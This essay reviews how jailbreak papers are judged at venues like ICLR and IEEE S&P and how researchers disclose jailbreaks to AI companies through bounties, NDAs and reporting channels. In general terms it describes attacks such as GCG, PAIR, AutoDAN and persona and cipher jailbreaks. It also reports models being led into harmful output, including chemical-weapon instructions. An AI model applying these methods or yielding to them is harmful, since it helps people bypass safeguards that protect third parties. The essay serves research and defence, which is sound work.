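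In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (ACL 2024), Zeng, Lin and colleagues stated that they had disclosed their results to Meta and OpenAI before publication, and that the prompts in the paper might therefore no longer work. ACL gave the paper one of that year's social impact awards.

The conference took place within the period that Lent and colleagues covered, and they counted no disclosure statements. Zeng and colleagues' paper contains one, so Lent and colleagues' keywords missed at least one well-known jailbreak study. No ACL rule prompted Zeng and colleagues to include the statement. They had put the paper online in January 2024, seven months before the conference, so a reviewer's request to warn the companies first would have come too late.

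One award-winning paper can't show what is usual, and its authors had more reason than most to expect attention. ACL venues have continued to publish jailbreak papers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking in the era of AI agents, cites at least two from the *Findings* of ACL 2026, *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* and *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. The rules for both submissions still left disclosure entirely to the authors.

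*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares existing attacks and defences rather than proposing a new method, has a broader disclosure statement. All the attacks it used were already public, but its results show which ones work best on which model, so the authors reported the results to developers of both commercial and downloadable models: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and LMSYS, the research group behind the Vicuna model.

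## What reviewers said about novelty and evaluation

Conferences reject very few papers on ethical grounds, so when a jailbreak paper is rejected, it is probably for scientific reasons. Reviewers may think the attack is too similar to an older one, or doubt that it works as well as claimed. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando (2025) argued that much of the field produces attacks that are too similar to older ones. ICLR accepted the piece as a blog post and included it as a poster at its 2025 meeting.

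### The case against routine jailbreak papers

Rando compares jailbreak research to the competition on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures on which teams tried for years to get the lowest error rate. Jailbreak researchers now compete for slightly higher attack success rates, which does little to explain why models fail.

Researchers attack a model's protections to find their weaknesses, and the early jailbreak papers did this well. They introduced GCG, an automated attack from 2023 that also worked on models it wasn't developed on, and methods that use one language model to attack another. Many later papers only show that a variation on a known method raises the success rate by about 5% on models already known to be vulnerable to that method. The most common type of these later papers presents a new fictional scenario for the model to act out.

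Rando argues that such gains matter little, and cites as evidence that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG and not with its slightly improved successors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers may keep using an old attack to compare new results with earlier ones. If stronger attacks exist and researchers don't use them, they will overestimate how robust their models are, which is a reason to take the successors more seriously.

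The comparison with buffer overflows is more convincing. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it, and an attacker can sometimes use the excess to take control. After an influential article explained how to exploit these flaws, another vulnerable program was mainly a problem for its developer, though researchers could still learn something from a way around a new protection.

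Rando sets out what a jailbreak paper at a main conference should do:

1. It should find a vulnerability in a model or defence that is supposed to be robust, using requests that the model's policy actually forbids. An example would be an attack that systematically gets past Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text.
2. It should not repeat a known vulnerability. A new role-play scenario or a new way of encoding a request doesn't qualify, and neither does a small change that gets an old attack past a patch. Attacks that alter a model's internal activity did qualify when they first appeared.
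3. It should explore new threat models as products change, for example in models that process images as well as text, or in agents.

Used as a strict checklist, these criteria would exclude some useful work. For example, a paper on a new kind of agent may have no earlier claim of robustness to disprove. The first criterion is still a good test for ordinary chatbot attacks, because breaking a model that had little safety training shows almost nothing about how well safety training works.

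The list leaves out efficiency. Suppose a known attack needs 1,000 attempts per request and a new version needs 20. Both exploit the same vulnerability, so the new version fails the second criterion, but many more people can run it, including developers who want to test their own models. USENIX Security and CCS both ask authors how practical an attack is, and by that standard a large reduction in attempts could be worth a paper, while a five-point gain in success rate usually isn't.

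### Six papers judged by these criteria

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) presented an automated attack called PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The attack needs only black-box access, meaning the attacker can send messages and read the replies but can't see inside the model. They released the paper in October 2023, presented it at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on the robustness of large general-purpose models, and revised it as late as July 2024.

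PAIR does well on the second criterion because it was an early attack of its kind, and Rando counts using language models to automate jailbreaks among the field's real advances. The same paper would look routine today because novelty depends on the date. A team that has to resubmit a paper six months later may therefore face a stronger novelty complaint, even if it has improved the experiments.

Two other papers from this period adapted the same long-established family of search algorithms. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) aimed to create jailbreaks that were harder to notice, and ICLR accepted it for its main programme. *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that searches for a single prompt that works with many different requests. It appeared at a workshop of the same ICLR meeting.

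The two papers had different aims, and a team may choose a workshop without trying the main conference, so the difference in venue doesn't show that the reviewers were inconsistent. But the pair shows how hard it is to define what counts as a small change. A reader focused on the algorithm would see two versions of one idea, while someone designing a filter would treat an attack that is hard to notice and one that works on every request as separate problems.

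*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, accepted at ICLR 2025, raises almost the opposite difficulty. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion call their attacks simple in the title, so reviewers looking for a clever new technique might have marked the paper down. They report a 100% success rate, as judged by GPT-4, on 12 models, including R2D2, which was specially trained to resist GCG. That meets the first criterion, and the attack's simplicity makes the finding more important because it suggests that attackers don't need sophisticated methods.

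An earlier version, presented at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reported a success rate of nearly 100%. That leaves almost no room for a higher rate, so a later paper about these 12 models would have to show that its attack uses fewer resources, works under tighter restrictions or produces more useful answers.

The other two papers mainly explain why jailbreaks work. ICLR 2025 gave an outstanding paper award to *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi, Panda and colleagues. They trace many jailbreaks to a shared weakness: safety training can affect mainly the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response. Three of the four reviewers gave the paper 10 out of 10, and the fourth gave it 8.

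In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues (2026) investigated why a jailbreak for one model often works on another. They found that attacks in which the model adopts a persona transfer far more often than attacks that use ciphers. They argue that ordinary language relies on internal representations that many models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of a particular model. This gives a team with a persona attack on one company's chatbot more reason to warn other companies. ICLR accepted the paper for 2026.

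| Paper | Where it appeared | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | NeurIPS 2023 workshop | Early automated attack with black-box access | The idea is no longer new |
| Lapid and colleagues | ICLR 2024 workshop | One prompt for many requests | Adapts a familiar search method |
| Liu and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | Harder to notice | Partly an improvement on known attacks |
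| Andriushchenko and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | Breaks a model with special training against attacks | No complicated new method |
| Qi and colleagues | ICLR 2025, outstanding paper | Gives many attacks a common explanation | Little under these criteria |
| Angell and colleagues | ICLR 2026 | Explains why attacks transfer | Not mainly a new vulnerability |

The table includes only papers that a conference or workshop accepted, so the comparison can't show how often ICLR rejects routine attacks. But it suggests that the criteria are too narrow for papers that explain known attacks. Angell and colleagues studied familiar kinds of jailbreak, yet their work fits Rando's broader aim, understanding vulnerabilities, better than most new attacks do.

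### Three replies

Rando records three responses from colleagues. The first is that reviewers should help judge a paper's impact, because researchers want to believe their own paper is the exception and can't easily judge it themselves. Rando thinks this is a good point and suggests that researchers discuss an idea with outside reviewers and colleagues while still developing it.

Advice given before the work is done is more useful than a conference review. By the time a reviewer rejects a routine paper, a doctoral student may have spent six months on it. Some ICLR reviewers will also have published incremental attacks themselves and may be reluctant to call the whole category uninteresting.

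The second reply is that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees but would rather have newcomers learn on more promising problems. The reply is a good argument for letting a student reproduce and extend a known attack, but a weaker one for accepting the result at a main conference, because the student learns much the same if the project ends as a workshop paper.

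Some colleagues also argued that the research was working, because AI products were getting harder to jailbreak. Rando agreed that they were, but attributed most of the improvement to companies surrounding their models with other components and keeping the details secret. Robustness against the most capable attackers remained unsolved, and people had broken every system in some way.

This answer somewhat undervalues the extra components. If a filter stops a harmful response, the user's safety doesn't depend on whether the model would have refused by itself. But secrecy makes such products harder to study. When an attack fails, outsiders often can't tell whether the model resisted it, a filter caught it or the company had suspended a suspicious account. A reviewer who asks for tests on the latest chatbot may therefore get a result that outsiders can't explain.

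### Objections that authors can answer

Besides an overall score, ICLR's reviewers give separate ratings for soundness and contribution, so a jailbreak paper can do well on one and badly on the other. Complaints about the evaluation mostly concern soundness, and authors often have time to fix the problem during ICLR's two weeks of discussion. Complaints about novelty concern the contribution, and extra experiments are unlikely to change that.

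| Objection | What authors can do in two weeks | Likely to settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | Regrade the saved responses, and check a sample by hand | Yes, if the results hold up |
| Few or old target models | Run the attack on newer models | Often, if the team can afford it |
| No defences tested | Add two or three existing defences | Partly |
| Unclear threat model | State what the attacker can see and do | Yes, unless the experiments assumed something else |
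| Small change to a known attack | Explain a difference that the reviewer missed | Seldom |

Good evidence supports the objection to weak judges. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) found that existing benchmarks overestimated how well jailbreaks worked, largely because they gave too much credit to poor responses. The paper introduced a better set of questions and a grading method that agreed more closely with human judgment. It also found that some jailbreaks made it harder to get harmful answers from an "uncensored" model. An attack can therefore get past a refusal and still fail, because the jailbreak itself may make the answer worse.

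A lenient judge can rank two attacks in the wrong order. Suppose attack A gets a harmful answer to 40% of requests and attack B to 30%. The judge recognises 95% of the harmful answers from both, but it also counts 10% of A's harmless responses and 35% of B's as successes. The error rate is higher for B because B produces long, confident text with little substance. The measured success rates are then 44% for A and 53% for B.

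- Attack A appears to succeed on 0.95 × 40% + 0.10 × 60% = 44% of requests.
- Attack B appears to succeed on 0.95 × 30% + 0.35 × 70% = 53%.

The judge's scores put B nine points ahead, although A is actually ten points better. Testing more requests with the same judge would only make the authors more confident in the wrong ranking. They could fix this by regrading the responses they already have with a better judge, which makes the objection one of the easiest to answer, though the new grades may show that the reviewer was right.

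Detecting a small improvement also takes more data than many authors may expect. A team needs nearly 700 requests for each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 85% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs fewer if it tests the attacks on the same requests and compares the results request by request. A paper that reports a five-point gain from 100 requests is therefore open to complaints about both novelty and evaluation.

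Old target models are harder to deal with. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers publish new attacks faster than anyone updates the benchmarks. Robustness estimates soon go out of date, and papers are hard to compare because they use different datasets, test software and judges. Authors can add a newer model, but a low success rate on it may only mean that the company acted after they reported the attack. Reviewers should check the date of that report before they count the result against the paper.

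A fair test against defences can require many experiments. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* compares 13 attacks, five defences and four automated judges. Conclusions based on attack success rates alone often changed when the comparison included other measures. Testing every combination would produce 260 results for each model. A team with one new attack could cover the same defences and judges with 20 results per model, so reviewers can reasonably ask for tests against a few existing defences. Expecting the whole comparison in two weeks would be less reasonable.

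The same objection applies to papers that propose defences, and Rando wants high standards for those too. For example, R2D2's developers had trained it to resist GCG, but Andriushchenko and colleagues broke it with a different attack that they adapted to each target. A defence paper should therefore include attacks by someone who knows about the defence and tries to get around it.

### Scores, replies and disagreement

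At ICLR, the best predictors of whether a reviewer changes a score are the original score and the other reviewers' scores. Author replies help most when a paper is close to the borderline. Another week of experiments would therefore do little for a jailbreak paper whose reviewers all dislike the basic idea, but using a stricter judge of attack success might change the decision if the reviewers are divided.

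ICLR doesn't simply accept the papers with the highest averages. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, a collection of conference statistics, gives the following figures for papers on all subjects:

| ICLR meeting | Average score, accepted | Average score, rejected | Lowest accepted | Highest rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.59 | 4.63 | 4.00 | 7.20 |
| 2024 | 6.44 | 4.73 | 3.60 | 8.00 |
| 2025 | 6.43 | 4.77 | 3.70 | 7.50 |

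Accepted and rejected papers have clearly different average scores, but the two groups overlap a great deal. In 2024, ICLR rejected a paper that averaged 8 and accepted one that averaged 3.6. These extreme cases may have unusual explanations, but they show that the area chair, who reads the arguments as well as the scores, can overrule the average.

Reviewers can also disagree in ways that an average score doesn't show. Scores of 8, 8, 5 and 3 have the same average as four scores of 6. For a jailbreak paper, the split scores might mean that two reviewers were impressed by a working attack while the others wanted to know why it worked. More experiments wouldn't necessarily resolve the disagreement. The area chair would have to decide whether a main conference should publish attack papers mainly for their results or for their explanations.

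The paper by Qi and colleagues is close to the other extreme, with all four scores at 8 or above. The average ICLR 2025 submission received 5.12, and papers chosen for oral presentation averaged 7.79. These four reviewers readily saw the value of a paper that explained several jailbreaks together, but one award winner can't establish what reviewers generally prefer.

When ICLR reset the 2026 scores after the OpenReview leak, jailbreak papers lost any increase in score they had gained by adding a stricter judge. The new area chair could still take the experiment into account, because the chairs had asked area chairs to judge how each discussion would have ended. ICLR reports that the overall relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to earlier years.

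Authors who receive poor scores often withdraw. ICLR had 5,042 withdrawals in 2026, about a quarter of all submissions. The acceptance rate was 27.4% with withdrawn papers included and 38.9% among the 13,763 papers that stayed until a decision. In 2025, withdrawn papers had an average score of 4.05, well below the average for rejected papers. Leaving out withdrawn papers when measuring how harshly ICLR treats jailbreak papers would therefore miss many of the papers that reviewers liked least.

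### How many jailbreak papers there are

ICLR's published totals don't separate submissions by subject, so nobody can calculate an acceptance rate for jailbreak papers from them. The available counts cover all released papers, whether or not a conference accepted them. Fang and colleagues cite a selected collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 and more than 200 attacks in research catalogues. They also cite an estimate of about 50,000 papers on language model safety in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

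The ratio of the 258 papers to that total, about 0.5%, is misleading because someone selected the papers, while the larger estimate covers a very broad subject. The number of attacks is more relevant to reviewers. The catalogues list over 200, and few reviewers will know them all, so some will miss a close predecessor and others will mistake a real advance for another variation.

ICLR's open archive would allow a better estimate. Researchers could search all submissions for the word "jailbreak", read the abstracts to remove papers that only mention jailbreaks, and compare the decisions with those for other papers from the same year. They would also need to separate new attacks from defences, benchmarks and explanations. Otherwise, a high acceptance rate for explanations could hide a low one for the routine attacks that Rando criticises.

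### Measuring what a new attack adds

A reviewer who calls an attack incremental usually relies on memory and judgment. Reviewers would benefit from a way to measure how much an attack shares with earlier ones, or how much it adds for people building defences.

*Jailbreak Foundry* makes the first kind of comparison easier. It uses several AI agents to turn each jailbreak paper into a working module, and tests all the modules under the same conditions. It reproduced 30 attacks, with success rates that were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than those in the original papers.

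That average is reassuring but doesn't prove that each copy was accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The average would be the same if 15 attacks came out 10 points too high and the other 15 came out 9.48 points too low. The individual differences are a better guide for a reviewer who wants to know whether a particular attack works as described.

The system also has a library of shared components, which reduces the work specific to each attack. This fits the complaint that many attacks repeat the same elements, but it is only indirect evidence, because every attack has to load requests, query a model and record the responses, and two quite different ideas could share all of that code. Two programs with little code in common may also exploit the same weakness.

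Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, propose measuring attacks by what they contribute to defenders. They use the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. An attack's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings when added to a collection, taken over every order in which the attacks could be added.

Suppose a developer trains a model on three attacks, A, B and C, and then measures the share of new jailbreaks it blocks. B is a close copy of A, while C exploits a different weakness.

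| Attacks used in training | New jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| B | 40% |
| C | 25% |
| A and B | 42% |
| A and C | 65% |
| B and C | 65% |
| A, B and C | 67% |

A adds 40 points if it joins before B but only 2 if it joins after. Each case happens in half of the possible orders, so A's Shapley value is (40 + 2) ÷ 2 = 21 points. B also gets 21. C adds 25 points in every order, so it has the highest value even though it is the least useful attack by itself. The three values add up to 67, the total for the whole collection.

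Unlike success rates, this reflects how much a developer learns from an additional attack. A and B might each succeed on 95% of requests and C on only 60%, yet the developer learns more from having A and C than from having A and B.

A simple Shapley score would still be unfair as a measure of novelty, because it ignores who published first. The team that discovered A would lose nearly half its credit when someone else published a copy. A reviewer should judge B by what it adds now that A is known, which is 2 points. The Shapley value is better suited to a developer who has all three attacks and wants to know which matter most.

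Both measures depend on the rest of the collection and on how the developer trains the model. A new attack may add little because it resembles an old one, or because the developer hasn't yet found a good way to learn from it, so a low score alone isn't a good reason to reject a paper. But if authors could show that training on their attack made a model noticeably safer than training on the known attacks did, that would answer the novelty complaint much better than another table of success rates.

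### A reviewer at IEEE S&P

In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a member of the IEEE S&P programme committee describes 20 papers reviewed over the conference's two cycles. The conference accepted two. Many of the others reported real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, and some of the technical work was impressive. Most failed because they read like technical reports, with a target, an attack and a result but no clear research question.

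The post doesn't mention jailbreaks. Most of the papers it discusses are about using AI, particularly language models, to find vulnerabilities, whereas jailbreak papers are about vulnerabilities in the models themselves. The reviewer also gives no individual reviews or scores. The post is therefore only indirect evidence about jailbreak papers, but the reviewer's main complaint easily applies to them, since a list of prompts that got past one chatbot is a technical report in the same sense.

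IEEE S&P accepted 118 of 925 submissions in the first cycle and 135 of 1,070 in the second, or about 12.7% overall. At that rate, a reviewer with 20 papers should expect two or three to be accepted, so the two acceptances don't suggest an unusually harsh reviewer. ICLR's rate for the same year was more than twice as high, but the two conferences attract different papers, so the rates don't show how either would treat the same attack.

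The reviewer wants authors to specify what kind of claim they are making. In a jailbreak paper, a prevalence claim would be about how many models are vulnerable, and an exploitability claim would be about what a real attacker needs. An impact claim would require evidence that the answers could help someone do harm. Authors who claim that a result generalises should test more than one version of one chatbot. A benchmark success rate alone doesn't establish any of these claims.

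The reviewer emphasizes the threat model most, comparing it to a contract with the reader, and thinks two vague sentences aren't enough. A machine learning team might write that its attacker has black-box access, then use information that an ordinary chatbot account doesn't provide. The results could still be correct, but for a different attacker from the one in the introduction. Rewording the threat model would fix this only if the team accepted a narrower claim.

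One of the two accepted papers was rather like a technical report, but the committee accepted it because the vulnerabilities were so serious. A jailbreak paper might qualify for the same exception if it showed, for instance, that an attacker could make a widely used assistant send out private documents.

The reviewer also advises authors to avoid words like "novel" and "first ever" because they invite suspicion. Jailbreak papers often need several qualifications to make such claims. Lapid and colleagues describe their attack as, to their knowledge, the first "automated universal black box jailbreak attack". The claim may well be true, but a reviewer who knows of an automated black-box attack would have to work out whether it was also universal, and the authors would have to explain the difference in their reply.

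## Notifying AI companies before publication

Zou and colleagues released GCG in July 2023, only shortly after telling the companies whose chatbots they had attacked. They expected some of their published examples to stop working and doubted that anyone could fully fix the underlying weakness. Some conferences now expect authors to warn companies earlier, but authors who try may struggle to find the right address or get no reply.

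### Three disclosure statements from 2026

In *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that they contacted the safety teams of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on January 21, 2026. They sent each company a technical report and were still in the disclosure process when they submitted their paper. They don't mention whether anyone replied.

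The paper was probably meant for the second CCS cycle of 2026, since it follows the CCS rules on artifacts and the team contacted the companies a week after the first deadline. CCS sets no date for notification, so the team did more than the call for papers required. However, the artifacts include a library of prompt templates with the harmful requests removed. This makes the files less offensive but leaves much of the method in them, so the warning gave the companies a head start only until the link became public.

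*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes attempts to notify Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, but received no meaningful reply. Finding no other way to report jailbreaks to the company, Rivasseau emailed individual researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One answered, accepted a detailed report and promised to pass it on. OpenAI replied within days to a report sent through its content form. Google didn't answer two reports sent through Gemini's reporting function.

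Rivasseau is keeping the code private until the companies deal with the problem. By June 5, one of the Google models seemed to give less harmful detail, and on June 9 Anthropic released a model with a restriction that Rivasseau had recommended. Rivasseau would like to believe that the report contributed but has no confirmation. Without an answer from the company, an author can't tell reviewers whether the company has fixed the problem or changed the model for some other reason.

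Owiredu-Ashley (2026) jailbroke commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in *ADVERSA* but did not notify any company, explaining that the successful attacks used well-known ways of framing a request and involved no new technical vulnerability. The paper still leaves out the exact prompts because they might help people misuse the models.

These two decisions are hard to reconcile. The companies already knew about the general weakness, but they didn't have these prompts, and a company can use an attack's wording to help block it. The *CASCADE* team used only published attacks and still reported its results to the developers. Owiredu-Ashley's argument is at least consistent with the paper, which mainly offers a way to measure how models respond. Authors who tell reviewers that their attack is new can't also claim that the company already knew about it.

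None of these papers reports agreeing on a publication date with a company. They describe notifying the company, or deciding not to, but not the full process of coordinated disclosure.

### Is there anywhere to report a jailbreak?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many AI companies have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks. They also object that the bounty programmes that accept jailbreaks impose broad non-disclosure agreements, and that companies grade the severity of reports themselves, often using criteria they keep private.

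Both authors have dealt with AI companies directly. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper told xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide variety of harmful requests. The report contained redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper sent it to the company's address for problems with its models and received only an automated response. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. The companies listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute its severity ratings and decide themselves when to update their safeguards.

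A broader survey supports the complaint about missing channels. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 96 had no public way to report a vulnerability. Only 11 companies mentioned jailbreaks in their policies, and three of those accepted them. The study was published at USENIX Security 2026, but the policies were collected in 2025 or earlier. The sample also includes many companies that don't develop their own models, and among model providers only 8% had no channel.

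Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 7, 2026 excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives a separate email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to safely report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Rivasseau sent the second message to a different address 13 days after the policy's date. The right address was easy to miss because it was in a document about software bugs, directly below a sentence that put jailbreaks out of scope.

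Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing reporting routes, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that wants these reports could start by putting its reporting address where someone who has found a jailbreak would look for it.

### Non-disclosure agreements and severity grades

The complaint about NDAs is better supported. Under the terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Researchers must apply to take part, and the main reward is for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer five questions about biological safety. OpenAI (2026) later added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. That may be more than a doctoral student earns in a year, but the NDA could prevent the student from using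 the result in a thesis.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar rule from Anthropic's bounty programme, which forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent. Secrecy can be justified at first. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, for instance, invited people to attack safeguards that the company hadn't yet deployed. The case for secrecy is much weaker once the company has deployed the safeguards and fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful responses but allow participants to describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

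Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty policy is less restrictive. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But it asks them to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone about a flaw in its own systems, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. It is also unclear whether these terms, written for software flaws, apply to jailbreaks that people report by email.

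If companies' vulnerability disclosure policies cover jailbreaks, they suit bug hunters better than academics. Anthropic presumes good faith if researchers test only to find and report a vulnerability, and exploit it no more than needed to show that it exists. One harmful response may be enough to show that a jailbreak exists, but researchers may need several hundred to estimate its success rate for a paper.

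Severity grades are harder to check from outside. OpenAI awards smaller sums for partial success at its own discretion. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it developed with other companies. It scores each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
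- how easily an attacker could find it

The scores add up to a severity level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. The scale answers part of the complaint, since outsiders can see the criteria and dispute how the company applied them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but would also like an independent expert to hear appeals.

Under the last criterion, discoverability, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero, while a public one gets the full score. Publishing a working method therefore raises its severity on this scale. That is a fair description of the risk, but it gives a company another reason to ask researchers to delay publication.

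### Why companies leave jailbreaks out of bug bounties

Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bug bounty, though SecurityWeek reports that the company still encourages researchers to report them. Google doesn't think a reward programme is the right way to handle problems with a model's content. Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from Google's policy: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

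The argument that an attack confined to the user's own session harms no one else makes sense in traditional security, where the main concern is whether an attacker can reach other people's data or accounts. It also holds when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing. But if the chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the likely victims are people who have never used the chatbot.

The feasibility argument is better, at least as a reason not to pay. A bounty makes sense when each payment removes one of a limited number of bugs. If people can keep finding new jailbreaks, the company could pay for hundreds without making its model much safer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about payment, it could provide an address for reporting jailbreaks and have someone answer the reports.

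Google relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. Users can report a particular response but have no suitable place to explain the method that produced it. They get no acknowledgement when they press the button, and Google doesn't guarantee that it will act on complaints sent through the form.

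Piao and colleagues also recorded why companies exclude AI flaws in general. Eight wanted clearer evidence of impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five objected that the results weren't reproducible. Authors can often address the last objection by stating in each report how often the relevant prompts produce the unwanted output, as Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends.

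Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies ignore jailbreak reports because a record of a known danger could help someone sue them later. They support this with an argument from legal scholars and with OpenAI's testimony in favour of a bill limiting liability. Neither shows that a company has ignored a report for this reason, and a short-staffed safety team would explain the silence equally well.

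### Newer routes

Anthropic now has a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model. Researchers submit them through HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports for companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can take part without an NDA, though Anthropic doesn't pay. They attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks is still closed, although such jailbreaks could do at least as much harm.

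FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration on July 1, 2026, lets a researcher send one report to several organisations. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The FLARE-AI form has six required fields. Researchers can choose the recipients or download the report and send it themselves, and FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, acknowledged that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports at launch.

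One option is to report the jailbreak to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. According to the university's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, CERT/CC experts will review each report and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a notice and assign a CVE ID, the standard reference number for a known vulnerability. This could help during peer review by giving the committee evidence that someone outside the research team had examined the problem.

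The benchmarking consortium MLCommons has concentrated on what researchers should publish. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight downloadable models with known types of attack. It reports an overall grade for each model, but gives results for each kind of harm only for the eight models combined. It withholds the prompts and code, though approved auditors and researchers can examine them under controlled conditions.

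Before publishing, MLCommons circulated preliminary results to its working group and outside experts. Under its notification rules, developers could decline publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of the eight models had such a ban. Maple and colleagues also decided not to publish each model's results for particular harms until they can give adequate margins of error. This is sensible because a mistaken claim that one model is unusually helpful with weapons would be unfair to its developer and might still attract people who want such help.

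| Route | What an academic may publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bio bounty | Nothing covered by the NDA | The public terms give no end date |
| Anthropic's address for jailbreaks | Details of the flaw, if the bug bounty terms apply | After written confirmation |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | The findings | Once the author and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
| FLARE-AI | FLARE-AI leaves this to the researcher | After any embargo that CERT/CC arranges |
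| MLCommons' approach | Methods and combined results, but not working prompts | After notice to the developers |

The MLCommons approach works well for a benchmark of known attacks. It is harder to apply to a paper whose main contribution is a new attack, because reviewers and readers need to know what the attack is. Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to ordinary coordinated disclosure, but authors with a conference deadline should still try to agree on a latest publication date when they send the report.

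### What counts as a fix

After patching software, a developer can usually rerun the reported attack to see whether it still works, but a jailbreak may become less reliable without disappearing. For example, an attack might succeed on 60% of attempts when it is reported and on 6% after the company updates its filters. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts after the update would still have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94²⁰).

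A patch that still lets one jailbreak attempt in 20 succeed may be good enough for insulting text, especially if the company suspends accounts after repeated attempts. For weapons instructions, that rate may be far too high. Anthropic's draft severity scale also covers jailbreaks that exploit a basic capability of the model and have no near-term remedy, so requiring authors to wait for a complete fix could postpone some papers indefinitely.

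It is a mistake to accept a fix that blocks only the prompts in the report. Authors can check for this by leaving some variations of the jailbreak out of the report and testing them after the company announces its fix. If the success rate on those is also low, the fix is probably more than a list of banned phrases. Authors should then send the company the remaining variations. They shouldn't use this check for a jailbreak so dangerous that a delay of a few days would matter.

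### Who needs to know when an attack transfers

When several companies use the same faulty software, a coordinator can often identify them from their lists of software components. But a jailbreak may work on models that share no code, and the only way to be sure is to test it on each one. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies share reports with competitors, so informing one company probably won't protect the customers of another.

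Authors should at least tell every company whose live product they successfully attacked. They already have the evidence, and it is hard to justify warning OpenAI but not Google when the paper reports success against both. For products they haven't tested, contacting a coordinator such as CERT/CC is better than emailing 30 companies. The coordinator can decide who needs the details, so authors don't have to attack more chatbots to find out which companies to notify.

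Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether bounty NDAs allow researchers who submit a universal jailbreak to one company to then report it to others. Authors should therefore contact all the affected companies before they enter the jailbreak in a bounty programme. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also arranged information sharing among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can't tell how much the members use this arrangement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish figures.

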